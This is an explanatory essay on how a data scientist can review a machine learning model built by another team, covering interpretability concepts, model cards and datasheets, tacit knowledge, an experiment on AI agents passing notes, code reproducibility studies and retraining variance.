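# Understanding a machine learning model that another team built: how far code, documentation and explanation tools take an expert reviewer

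## What a reviewer receives and what full understanding would mean

A machine learning model is a rule, derived from data by a computer, for turning inputs into outputs. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and email services to catch spam. Someone other than the builder often has to answer for the model. A second data scientist, the reviewer, receives the working model from a colleague, along with its code and some documentation, and has to judge whether anyone understands it well enough to use it.

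The reviewer can program, knows the standard methods and can open every file, but needs more than time to understand the model. Many papers explain why, though their central term, "interpretability", is poorly defined. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers called models "interpretable" for quite different reasons, often without defining the word. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

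### How a model comes about

Most models in practical use come from supervised learning, in which a model learns from past cases whose answers are recorded. A lender might have records of ten thousand old loans, each showing the borrower's details and whether the borrower repaid. Each kind of detail, such as age or income, is an input variable. The builder writes the training code or, more often, takes most of it from a software library.

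*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the steps in building and training a neural network, a model made of many simple connected units. The builder first fixes the architecture, which is the number of units and how they connect. This still allows an enormous range of functions, one for each combination of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each connection passes information on. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the recorded answer. The training code starts with initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the average loss on the training data. The builder then tests the model on cases held back from training and, if it does badly, changes the settings and trains it again.

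The product is the trained model, a file of learned numbers or rules, which a surrounding system puts to use. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a spam filter in which the model outputs a level of confidence that a message is spam, and a separate decision rule discards every message that scores above some threshold. The rule also deserves the reviewer's attention, because changing the threshold in a loan system can cause it to reject many more people even if the model's weights stay the same.

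Training code contains only instructions for a search, so the model's learned behaviour does not appear in it. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), an interview study with data scientists, explains that programmers change what a hand-written program decides by editing its code, while data scientists usually keep the learning algorithm and change the training data. The same training code, run on two lenders' records, can therefore produce two models that treat the same applicant differently. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) concludes that source code alone teaches a reviewer very little about a machine learning model, because it shows the learning method and not the rule drawn from the data. It adds that experts often struggle to predict even ordinary software's behaviour from its source code.

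Lipton gives an example of behaviour that nobody programmed. If the only orange objects in a set of training images are basketballs, an image classifier may learn to label every orange object as a basketball. It would score well on held-out images from the same collection, and nothing in its training code would refer to the colour orange.

### Disclosure, interpretability, explanation

Developer-side transparency is the developer's disclosure of code, data, trained model and documentation, whether or not anyone understands them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists what a developer can disclose: the model, its objective, design parameters such as weights, the code, the training data and their sources, the size of the dataset, and the validation protocols with their results. An inspector could check whether each item has been disclosed. The same paper warns against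 settling for a high-level description. For example, a statement that a hiring algorithm takes "fairness" into account does not show whether its training data favour one group.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs, so it depends on the person as well as the model. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, describe the usual view of it as a match between someone's mental model of how a system will behave and its actual behavior. On that view, a model may be interpretable to its builder but not to a reviewer. The 22 practitioners they interviewed, from 20 companies, seemed to treat interpretability less as a fixed property of a model than as something colleagues in different roles work out together.

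An explanation is a statement, plot or score given to a particular person to show why a model gave an output or how it behaves. *NEWRON* (2021), following definitions by Arrieta and colleagues, treats explanation as an interface between model and person that must represent the model accurately and make sense to the person. These demands can conflict, because an accurate account may contain a million numbers, and a sentence simple enough for everybody to understand may misdescribe the model.

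A reviewer can have full access to a system without understanding it, but the two are easy to confuse. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, objects that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works. An article in Scientific American uses the term "glass box" for a system whose algorithm, training data and model are all open to view, and reports that researchers sometimes describe aspects of even these systems as a black box. The confusion matters wherever a law or a bank's policy imposes a duty to explain, because a developer can disclose everything without helping anyone understand the system.

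### Three senses of a transparent model

Lipton identified three things a person might have to understand for a model to count as transparent: the whole model, its parts, and the method that trained it.

Lipton uses the term simulatability for a person's ability to grasp the whole model. The person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind the prediction. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A linear model (a weighted sum) with a great many input variables, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that a tree can be huge while the path for any one case stays short. A reviewer could then compute one applicant's result by hand without knowing much about the rest of the tree.

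Lipton calls a model decomposable when each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs cannot meet this standard. Even when the inputs are easy to understand, a reviewer can misread a weight as a fact about one input, when it also depends on which other inputs the builder included. Lipton points out that the weight linking flu vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

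Lipton uses the term "algorithmic transparency" for transparency of the training method. With linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, but Lipton says there is no such assurance for deep networks. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, appear to contradict him. They call the training of a network algorithmically transparent and note that students in a first course often write it themselves. The disagreement looks mostly verbal, since Duede and Davey mean that anyone can follow the steps of the procedure, while Lipton means that nobody can show in advance that the steps will work on a new problem.

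Stein and Raidl go further than either, arguing that even designers with full access to training do not fully understand how the weights evolve during it. Small differences in the starting weights may grow into large ones, each update affects the next, and the whole process depends on the particular training data. They argue by analogy with complex systems in the natural sciences, and claim only that some of this opacity "may" be irreducible. Even if they are wrong and someone one day fully explains how networks learn, a reviewer would still need to know what a particular trained model had learned. *Trust in Data Science* (2020), a field study of corporate data science teams, shows how easily one kind of explanation replaces the other. The data scientists found it difficult and often impossible to explain why a model made a specific decision, so they explained how the algorithm worked in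 general.

### What disclosure to an expert leaves in place

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), she wanted to match each form of opacity to the measures that could prevent harm from it. One source is secrecy, when a company or state withholds how its system works. Another is lack of skill, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) compares to a motorist looking under the bonnet without knowing anything about engines. The third is scale and complexity. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises the point, machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once, which fits badly with the scale on which people reason and the kinds of meaning they look for.

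When a colleague gives every file to a data scientist, secrecy is no longer an obstacle to understanding the model, and lack of skill is at most a small one. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) cautions that practical human limits go beyond technical illiteracy. A reviewer who knows credit scoring thoroughly may know little about medicine. More training or a second reviewer can fill that gap, but neither the files nor the training makes the model simpler.

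In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside opacity caused by concealment or missing expertise and studies the kind that troubles even skilled builders and users. One of her cases is the Large Hadron Collider, where sorting algorithms discard all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Physicists there were considering deep learning for the sorting, which is faster, but nobody can reconstruct why it keeps one collision and discards another. Some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare". Creel argues that all the information needed to produce the output is present, but not always in the form of reasons that a human can follow, however skilled.

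Duede and Davey give a good reason to doubt that a model is hard to understand simply because it is large. In 1977 Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours suffice to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their program checked 1,834 graphs and ran for over a month, and no human can check the resulting proof step by step. Yet Appel and Haken could in principle state, at any moment, what the program was doing and why, because it was carrying out their own method. If a neural network trained on examples classified the same 1,834 graphs as colourable, a person could read every weight and say which graph the network was processing. They could not say how it was classifying that graph, because it would not be following a method that someone had devised and could state.

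Hand-written code does not guarantee such a method either. Creel describes climate models that have accumulated "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no principled basis, until the original algorithm no longer describes what the program does. Some small trained models, by contrast, are readable, so the reviewer cannot settle the matter by asking whether a model came from machine learning.

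### Four questions

"Do you understand this model?" bundles together several questions, and a reviewer can be in a position to answer some of them and not others:

1. What will the model output on a new input?
2. Why did it give this output?
3. Where does it fail?
4. Why did its builders make it this way?

The question about outputs is the easiest to test. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to run a model by hand on a given input and then work out the result for a slightly changed one. They treat success at these tasks as necessary for understanding the model, but not sufficient. They also distinguish understanding a single result and its close neighbours from understanding the entire trained model.

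"Full" understanding means being able to answer all four questions for every input the model may receive. A reviewer may have good grounds to approve a model without meeting this strict standard, but the standard is useful because it shows what is missing from the reviewer's understanding.

A reviewer may be able to predict and explain a model's output without seeing where the model fails, as in a medical case that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Someone who could read the model could predict its output for such a patient and explain that asthma reduced the score. But the patients with asthma had probably done better because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients might lose the care that had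 kept them alive. The file contains the rule about asthma but not the treatment that produced it, so a reviewer who didn't know about the treatment would not see this failure.

The four questions come apart even in a model small enough to write out in full. Suppose that a lender's model has five yes/no inputs. Being employed adds two points, owning a home adds one, being an existing customer adds one, a missed payment in the past year takes away two, and applying online takes away one. The model approves anyone with at least two points. Five yes/no inputs allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, so a table of 32 rows covers every applicant there could ever be. Nine rows end in approval and 23 in refusal. Here are six of them, namely one applicant and the five rows that differ from that applicant in a single input:

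| Employed | Owns home | Missed payment | Existing customer | Applied online | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | no | yes | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | no | no | approve |

With all 32 rows, the reviewer can fully answer the question about outputs. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to fill in the output column, and the table specifies exactly one.

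The table explains fairly well why the model refused this applicant. Owning a home, being an existing customer or applying at a branch would each have changed the result, and the table gives no ground for calling any one of them *the* reason. An applicant would probably want to hear about the branch, since that is the easiest to change. The table does not show how the model computes its results, since a decision tree, or the same sum with every number doubled, could produce the same 32 rows.

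The table alone does not show where the model fails, because it lists decisions and not whether borrowers repaid. The reviewer could add a column with the share of past borrowers in each row who repaid, but some rows may have had no borrowers, and a lender does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. In most rows, some borrowers will have repaid and others not, and no rule that uses only these five inputs can tell them apart.

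The 32 rows do not show why applicants lose a point for applying online. Perhaps an advertising campaign one year brought in online borrowers who repaid badly. Perhaps the builders were worried about fraud and added the penalty by hand, or perhaps the training data came from a period when the website let people skip half the form. Each explanation fits all the rows equally well, but each would call for a different decision about whether to keep the penalty. A realistic model has too many combinations to list, but a longer table would not answer this question. The reason is in the builders' records if they wrote it down, and otherwise it is tacit knowledge that only they have.

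## Reading the documentation and questioning the builders

The builders' documents may explain why the lender's model penalizes online applications. A description of the training data could mention a change to the website, or a log of design decisions could show that someone added the penalty by hand. A reviewer reads such documents both to learn how well the model performs and to find reasons that the trained model does not contain.

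### What the documents should contain

A model card is a short standard document that states a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their template covers the model's type and version, its intended uses, the performance measures, and the training and test data. It also includes separate test results for different groups, because a good average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. It ends with sections on ethical considerations and remaining warnings.

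Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a companion document for data in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). In a datasheet, the dataset's creators explain why they made it, what each record represents, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the records, what uses suit the data and who maintains it. The explanation of cleaning is especially useful to a reviewer because deleted records may leave no trace in the remaining file. If the lender's builders had dropped every application with a missing income, the remaining records would look complete.

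An internal handbook contains the information colleagues need to run and change the model. It should define each input variable and give its source, and explain how to repeat the training, who approves a new version and what to do when the model malfunctions. It should also record the designs that the builders tried and rejected. Banking guidance and European law require some of this documentation.

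A reviewer may have to gather the documentation from several places. Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, interviewed 12 practitioners at one semiconductor company, where staff kept documentation in slide decks, wiki pages, ticketing systems and files stored beside the code. Some teams wrote "architecture decision records", short notes that give the reason for a design choice. Practice varied between projects, some people kept private notes, and a few thought their systems needed very little documentation. In some cases the training data served as the implicit specification of the model. A reviewer of such a project has no separate statement of what the model should do, and so has trouble telling a fault from intended behaviour.

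### How complete and how clear the cards are

Published model cards tend to contain more about how the builders made a model than about where it fails, which is what a reviewer most needs to know. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Counting filled sections does not establish whether their contents are true or clear, and public cards may be a poor guide to companies' internal documents.

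Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, looked at whether readers could use a card that did have text. They first showed the card to ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten said the amount of text made it hard to skim the card and understand the model. Several objected to the card's description of the training data as "fairly neutral", and one asked what that could even mean. Another called such ethics statements a "cop-out", because their writers admit to some bias without saying where it is. One specialist thought cards were uninformative because developers found them difficult to make.

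The researchers then gave a standard card to 20 analysts who used machine learning in their work but had no degree-level training in it, statistics or computer science. Half wrote code daily or weekly, and the rest rarely or never did. The card described a sentiment classifier, a model that labelled sentences as positive or negative. Almost half of the analysts could not correctly say what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier and could not say what its outputs would be. Two thought the more general model it was built on also analysed sentiment, one mistook the training dataset for the model, and one gave no answer. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident.

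These analysts were not reviewers in the sense used here. A data scientist who works with language would probably have recognised the training dataset's name and guessed the task from it. But some of the confusion would affect experts too. The builders had started from a general language model, compressed it and then trained the smaller version further on sentiment, so the reader had to combine information from two cards. A reviewer who reads only the card for the last stage can miss a weakness from an earlier stage.

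Crisan and colleagues also built an interactive card, on which readers could type their own sentences and see how the model labelled them. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. The researchers had also rewritten the text and changed the layout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interactivity. In addition, the analysts always saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when they reached the interactive one. Crisan and colleagues attribute the benefits mainly to the careful arrangement of information.

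In the sessions with specialists, one participant first thought that the model did well on a particular group, then noticed how few examples of that group the test contained and changed their mind. If a card gives 95 per cent accuracy for a group of 20 people, the model made one error, and it might easily have made three on another 20.

### What the builders do not write down

A reviewer can learn from documentation only what someone has recorded. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who kept models running in live products for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. Seven raised problems with tacit knowledge, which the paper calls "tribal knowledge". One engineer described parts of a system that nobody touched because they already worked and the main developer had left the company. Another had no clear expectation of what some old models should be doing because they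 were poorly documented.

The engineers attributed much of this to speed. One said that the team learned faster than it could document, and that people did not want to read so many versions of the documentation. Staff departures made the problem worse. Some teams relied on staff to set sensible limits for each input so that the system could reject, for example, a negative age, and those limits became hard to maintain after the people who understood the data left.

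The interviews show that experienced people regard tacit knowledge as an obstacle, and they include concrete examples of how it arises. But seven out of 18 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and open calls, and they asked broad questions about the work, so an engineer who never mentioned tacit knowledge may still have depended on it.

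Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, found much the same in 17 interviews, mostly at start-ups and smaller companies. Practitioners learned about their data and models during a project and shared that knowledge in conversation. One had learned from user feedback which errors mattered. Another occasionally ran scripts to catch data faults they had noticed over time. Such insights often went into the code but rarely into a document. Only one interviewee, from a city's analytics office, described a deliberate effort to write them down. These organisations were short of money and staff, so a large bank with a department for checking models may keep better records.

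The same interviews show that a reviewer without this knowledge could be badly mistaken. One shopping company recommended products from a small set of familiar brands because its records for other brands were messy and it lacked the resources to clean them. Someone who saw only these recommendations might well conclude that customers preferred those brands. At another company, each round of retraining on more data had caused unpredictable drops in performance, so the team put off adding new and more varied data for as long as it could. A reviewer who did not know this might think the gaps in the training data were an oversight.

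A document's intended reader also affects what goes into it. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Data Science Workers Communicate Intermediate Results?*, interviewed eight data science workers in the United States. Several said they showed senior people only the improvements, to keep support for the project. One wrote a general description of a model for customers and kept a more detailed account of the training for the team. Between peers, a screenshot of a chart or some code was often enough. Eight people, half of them doctoral students, cannot represent a profession, but their habits are a reason for a reviewer to ask for the version that the team wrote for itself.

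Handing a model to another team exposes these gaps. In *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Mailach and Siegmund (2023) analysed 73 recorded talks, about 66 hours, from an online community of people who put models into use. Speakers said the receiving team needed the right version of the code, the right weights and the steps that prepared the inputs, and often had to rebuild those steps in a different programming language. One speaker had spent weeks in meetings and emails helping a colleague load a model, and the process began again with the next version. Some teams rewrote the entire model and then had to establish that it behaved like the original.

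The talks date from 2020 to 2022, so they do not describe the tools of 2026. Most of the speakers held leading positions and chose their own subjects, and Mailach and Siegmund deliberately gave no frequencies for particular failures. The receiving teams wanted to run the models rather than review them. But if a team cannot get a model to run from its documentation, the documentation is incomplete, whatever the team's purpose.

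Two further studies help show how widespread such complaints are. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations and identified documentation as one of four main areas of difficulty, alongside communication, engineering and process. At several organisations they could speak to only one person, so they heard only that person's account. Azamnouri and colleagues spoke to several people in different roles, but all at one company, and let them revise or delete parts of the transcripts before the analysis. This protected the participants but may also have removed some of the less flattering accounts.

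### Could better records replace the builders?

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that records could never fully replace the people who wrote a program. He described a group that set out to extend a compiler another group had built. The second group had the full documentation, the annotated code and personal advice from the original builders. In several important cases, it still proposed patches that ignored features the compiler already had, although the documentation discussed those features at length. The original builders saw these mistakes at once and could suggest simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

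In Naur's view, the first group had a "theory" of the program, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory in this sense can do something intelligently and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say how it relates to the part of the world it deals with and why each part of the code is as it is, and can judge how best to change it to meet a new demand.

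Naur thought that nobody could write all this down because of the last of these abilities. To meet a new demand well, a programmer has to see how it resembles something the program already does. Naur held that people recognise such resemblances without being able to reduce them to rules, much as they recognise faces or tunes. If so, written rules cannot contain everything the builders know. He concluded that a new team cannot rebuild the theory from documents alone, and that newcomers should work closely with people who already have it. He considered a program dead once its original team had dissolved, even if it continued to run.

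One reply is that better documentation would capture most of what matters. A reviewer needs to know why the builders removed certain records, which groups they tested and what went wrong, and anyone can write those facts down. The reviewer does not have to extend the model elegantly. The interviews are limited evidence, but they mostly support this reply. The engineers who complained of tacit knowledge blamed haste, staff departures and the number of versions, and the city analytics office showed that a team can record changes to its data if it decides to. Hopkins and Booth likewise attribute the reliance on unwritten knowledge to too little investment, and they call for comprehensive standards.

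Naur could answer that builders do not know in advance what a reader will ask. The lender's team might have recorded every decision that seemed important but left out the change to the website, because nobody then suspected that it would affect repayment. A builder can make the connection when a reviewer asks about online applications. This seems right, and it is a good argument for speaking to the builders, but it does not show that their answers can't be added to the file for the next reviewer.

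His compiler example is also weaker evidence against documents than it appears. The second group had personal advice as well as documentation and still went wrong, so the example does not compare the two. It does show that a competent reader can have a document containing the relevant fact and fail to see that the fact applies.

### An experiment with known answers

Both sides assume that the builders understand what they have built. When a handover fails in a company, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the builders never knew something or knew it and did not write it down. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated these possibilities using AI agents (language models that act step by step) in small artificial worlds whose rules the experimenter knew.

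Each of the 56 worlds was a text program with hidden rules. In one of them, an agent saw two dials, two buttons and four lamps. It had to work out that two of the lamps showed how to set the dials, and that the first button started a timed operation and the second completed it. An agent scored from 0 to 5 depending on how far it got in one attempt. The layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same, so copying an earlier sequence of actions did not help.

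Liu compared four main conditions. In the first, agents started with no information. In the second, they received a note of at most 300 characters from the world's designer stating the rules. In the third, a chain of eight agents made one attempt each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next, who saw nothing else from earlier attempts. In the fourth, a single agent made all eight attempts and remembered everything. The table gives the mean scores. For the chain and the single agent, they cover the fifth to eighth attempts, after there had been time to learn.

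| AI model | No note | Chain of notes | Single agent with full memory | Designer's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

Every model came close to full marks with the designer's note, so 300 characters were enough to pass on the rules. The agents' own notes were much less complete. gpt-6.1-sol's notes correctly covered 30 per cent of a world's rules after the first attempt and 50 per cent by the fifth, then stopped improving. Each new note kept a correct rule from the previous one 89 per cent of the time, but added a missing rule only 14 per cent of the time.

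Liu concludes that the writers mostly had not yet understood the rules they left out. Compared with gpt-6.1-sol working alone, the chain lost an average of only 0.03 points in worlds that the model alone solved within two attempts, but 1.01 points in worlds that it solved only after the fourth attempt or never. Telling the writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open did not help either, as one would expect if they lacked the knowledge rather than a way to record it.

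Giving the writers more evidence did help. In one variant, the writer of each note could read the full record of every earlier attempt, although the next agent still received only 300 characters. On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol had lost most, this raised its score from 1.65 to 3.47. Liu picked those worlds for their large losses, so the gain there is probably larger than the typical benefit. Over all 56 worlds, the score rose from 3.77 to 4.16, which recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points the chain had lost. When a rule takes several attempts to discover, the early evidence for it is scattered across those attempts. If each writer passes on only conclusions, later agents can't combine the observations needed to find the rule.

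These results give only limited support to the reply to Naur. A short text was enough for a newcomer to succeed, and on the ten hardest-hit worlds a fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent whose experience it recorded. But Liu admitted a world only if a reference model usually succeeded with the designer's note, so the experiment could hardly have found knowledge that resists being written down. The results do give Naur some support on a smaller point, that writing down the facts was not enough, as with the compiler. Several designer's notes that stated every rule failed Liu's check until someone reworded them.

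The experiment does not show how large the loss would be between people. Each successor in a chain was another copy of the same model, so writer and reader shared a background more fully than two data scientists ever do. The agents could not ask each other questions, whereas a reviewer can usually question the builders. The worlds had rules but no history of decisions, so nothing in them corresponds to the reason for the lender's penalty. In an earlier experiment that Liu describes, chains of people who left each other messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Those players did not face a new layout each time, which may explain the difference. Liu, the sole author, does not claim that the loss would be as large in real work and has not released the code for others to check.

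Builders may not know why their own model behaves as it does, and interviews with engineers give direct evidence of this. Four of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed described finding that a change worked and only then looking for a reason. One said that people try everything and then "backfit some nice-sounding explanation". Another admitted to having no idea when customers sometimes asked why a model had made a certain prediction, and to offering them conjectures. Naur's programmers had devised the structure they were explaining, whereas the builders of a trained model chose the data and the settings, and training produced the rule. They may therefore be guessing about the rule much as the reviewer is.

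### What to ask the builders

The reviewer should read everything first, write down what the model appears to do and why, and then ask the builders to correct that account. People can notice a mistake in someone else's description more easily than they can list everything they know. The questions below cover the gaps that documents commonly leave. The reviewer should record the answers in the file, with the name of the person who gave them.

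1. *What exactly does the model output, and what existing model or data did you start from?* Cards can leave the basic task unclear, and a weakness may come from an earlier stage that has its own card or none.
2. *Where does it do worst, and how many cases is that based on?* Developers often leave out evaluation and limitations, and a result for a small group may be luck.
3. *Which records did you drop, repair or distrust?* People often pass on such knowledge only in conversation, and the data that remain may not reveal it.
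4. *What did you set by hand, and what happened without it?* The trained model contains the penalty for online applications but not the worry about fraud that may have led to it.
5. *What did you try that failed, and can I see the original results?* Presentations to managers favour successes, and a summary written from an earlier summary may have lost observations whose importance nobody had yet seen.
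6. *Did you have this reason before you saw the result, or did you think of it afterwards?* If it came afterwards, the reviewer should record it as a guess and ask what test could prove it wrong.
7. *Which parts do you avoid changing, and who built them?* These are the likeliest places for knowledge to have left with a former colleague. If nobody can reach that person, the reviewer should record the reason as unknown and not accept a plausible one from someone who was not there.

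## Reading the code and rerunning the training

The reviewer can check many of the builders' answers against the training code. The code shows which records the team dropped, which settings it fixed by hand and which cases it held back for testing. The reviewer has to rerun the code to find out whether the team's files are enough to produce the delivered model.

### Following the data to the input variables

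The reviewer can start by following one record, such as a single loan, from the source database to the row of numbers that enters training. If the code opens a file on a colleague's own computer, some of the data are probably missing from the handover. If the final table has a column that no line of code creates, somebody probably added it by hand, perhaps in a spreadsheet. The reviewer should also count the records before and after each step, because some failures produce no error message. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a guide to rerunning one experiment that includes a check for datasets that load empty.

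If the company has added or corrected records since the training, its database may no longer supply the data the model was trained on. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 interview and survey studies and found that practitioners often had trouble keeping track of data versions and origins. Live inputs also commonly differed from training inputs, and many teams had no way to detect this. The difference can arise when one piece of code prepares old records and another prepares new applications. The reviewer can run the same applicant's data through both and compare the results.

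Manual steps are especially easy to miss in a Jupyter notebook, a document in which a data scientist writes code in short blocks called cells, runs them in any order and sees the results underneath. Whatever a cell creates stays in memory until the session ends, even if the author deletes the cell. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) describes a deep learning tutorial that displayed valid results although one of its functions was no longer in the notebook. The author had presumably run the function before it disappeared. Cell numbers that skip or run out of order are a warning sign. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) found out-of-order cells in 36 per cent of the notebooks whose running order could be reconstructed. The reviewer should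 restart the session and run every cell from top to bottom to expose such gaps.

### Rebuilding the software

Training code relies on libraries, collections of code that other people maintain and change. If a library is missing, the program usually stops with an error that names it. A newer version with a different default setting is more dangerous because training may finish normally but produce a different model. A list of exact library versions guards against both problems, and a packaged copy of the whole software environment gives fuller protection. Pimentel and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of the notebooks they tried to run came with a list of libraries, and for nearly two thirds of those, the listed libraries failed to install.

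*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) measured how much documentation and a ready-made software environment help people rerun research code from computational social science. Participants completed 72.2 per cent of their tasks when they worked from uncurated outside repositories and set up the software themselves, 84.2 per cent when they had carefully prepared documentation, and 90.0 per cent when they also had a ready-made environment. The outside repositories may also have contained harder code, so better documentation may not account for all of the first increase. Participants' self-rated familiarity with programming had no significant relation to their success, which suggests that an expert reviewer's skill may not make up for a missing environment.

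### How often published code gives the published result

Several research teams have run other people's public code in bulk. Pimentel and colleagues collected notebooks from GitHub repositories created up to April 2018. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) covered notebooks accompanying biomedical papers. Nguyen and colleagues chose notebooks from repositories starred by at least four users. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) sampled 100 replication packages, the bundles of code and data that researchers publish with a paper. Wang and colleagues had five people separately rerun results from 36 papers at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

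| Study | What the researchers tried to run | Ran in full | Matched the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 GitHub notebooks | 24.11% | 4.03% |
| *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* | Notebooks from biomedical papers | 7.61% | 5.56% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 popular notebooks | 18.5% | Not tested |
| *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* | 100 replication packages | 40% | 14% |
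| Wang and colleagues | 1,463 machine learning results | 82.8% | 70.3% |

The 2019 figure of 4 per cent is a poor forecast for a handover between colleagues. Many of those notebooks were personal experiments, and the researchers ran the cells in the order of their saved numbers, which could itself cause failures. According to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), the same team later raised the rate from 4.90 to 15.04 per cent by trying other orders. Nguyen and colleagues object to counting a notebook as broken when it lacks only a data file or a library. A reviewer can often get a missing file by asking for it. Their paper puts the share of notebooks with errors beyond repair at 21.3 per cent, but is inconsistent about whether this is a share of all the notebooks or only of the failing ones.

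The 70 per cent figure, however, is probably too high. Wang and colleagues considered only papers that had released code, and then excluded those with unavailable materials, heavy computing needs or closed models. Of the 1,029 results that matched, 398 required only testing a model, not training it. In a further 12.5 per cent of the full set, the code ran to the end but gave an incompatible number. These cases are the most worrying for a reviewer because no error message flags them. In the software engineering sample, 30 per cent of the packages that ran in full also gave different results.

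### Retraining and comparing the scores

Even with the same data and software, a retrained model will rarely match the delivered one exactly. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the cases, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. A rerun with another seed gives a somewhat different model, so the reviewer needs to know how large a difference is normal.

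Wang and colleagues write the score from a rerun as *Y* = μ + *D* + ε, where μ is the average score that the intended procedure would give, *D* is a lasting shift caused by departing from that procedure, and ε is random variation between runs. Repeating the training averages out ε but does not change *D*. If the reviewer filters the records wrongly, averaging a hundred reruns gives a more precise estimate of the wrong procedure's average score, μ + *D*.

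They then use five runs to set a range for one further score. The margin on each side of the mean is 2.776 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5), where *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores and 2.776 is the multiplier for a 95 per cent range from five runs. They never let the margin fall below 1 per cent of the mean. Suppose five reruns of the lender's training give accuracies of 84.1, 84.6, 83.9, 84.4 and 84.0 per cent. The mean is 84.2, *s* is 0.292 and the margin is 0.89, so a delivered model should score between about 83.3 and 85.1 per cent.

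If the builders reported 86 per cent, the reviewer should look for a difference in the data, settings or libraries. The team may also have trained twenty models and delivered the one with the best test score, which would then be partly due to luck. A score inside the range is weaker evidence of a match when the range is wide, because a wide range can hide real differences. For 22.4 per cent of the results that Wang and colleagues examined, the reruns agreed with the published score but differed from one another by more than a tenth of that score.

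### Mistakes that a rerun repeats

A faithful rerun also reproduces the builders' errors. One of the most common is leakage, in which the training data or inputs contain information that the model would not have in real use, or the test cases are unrepresentative in a way that raises the model's test score. Suppose that 200 of the lender's 1,000 test loans also appear in the training data. If the model gets all 200 right and 80 per cent of the other loans, its test accuracy is 84 per cent. Every faithful rerun will reproduce that figure, but the lender should expect 80 per cent on new applicants.

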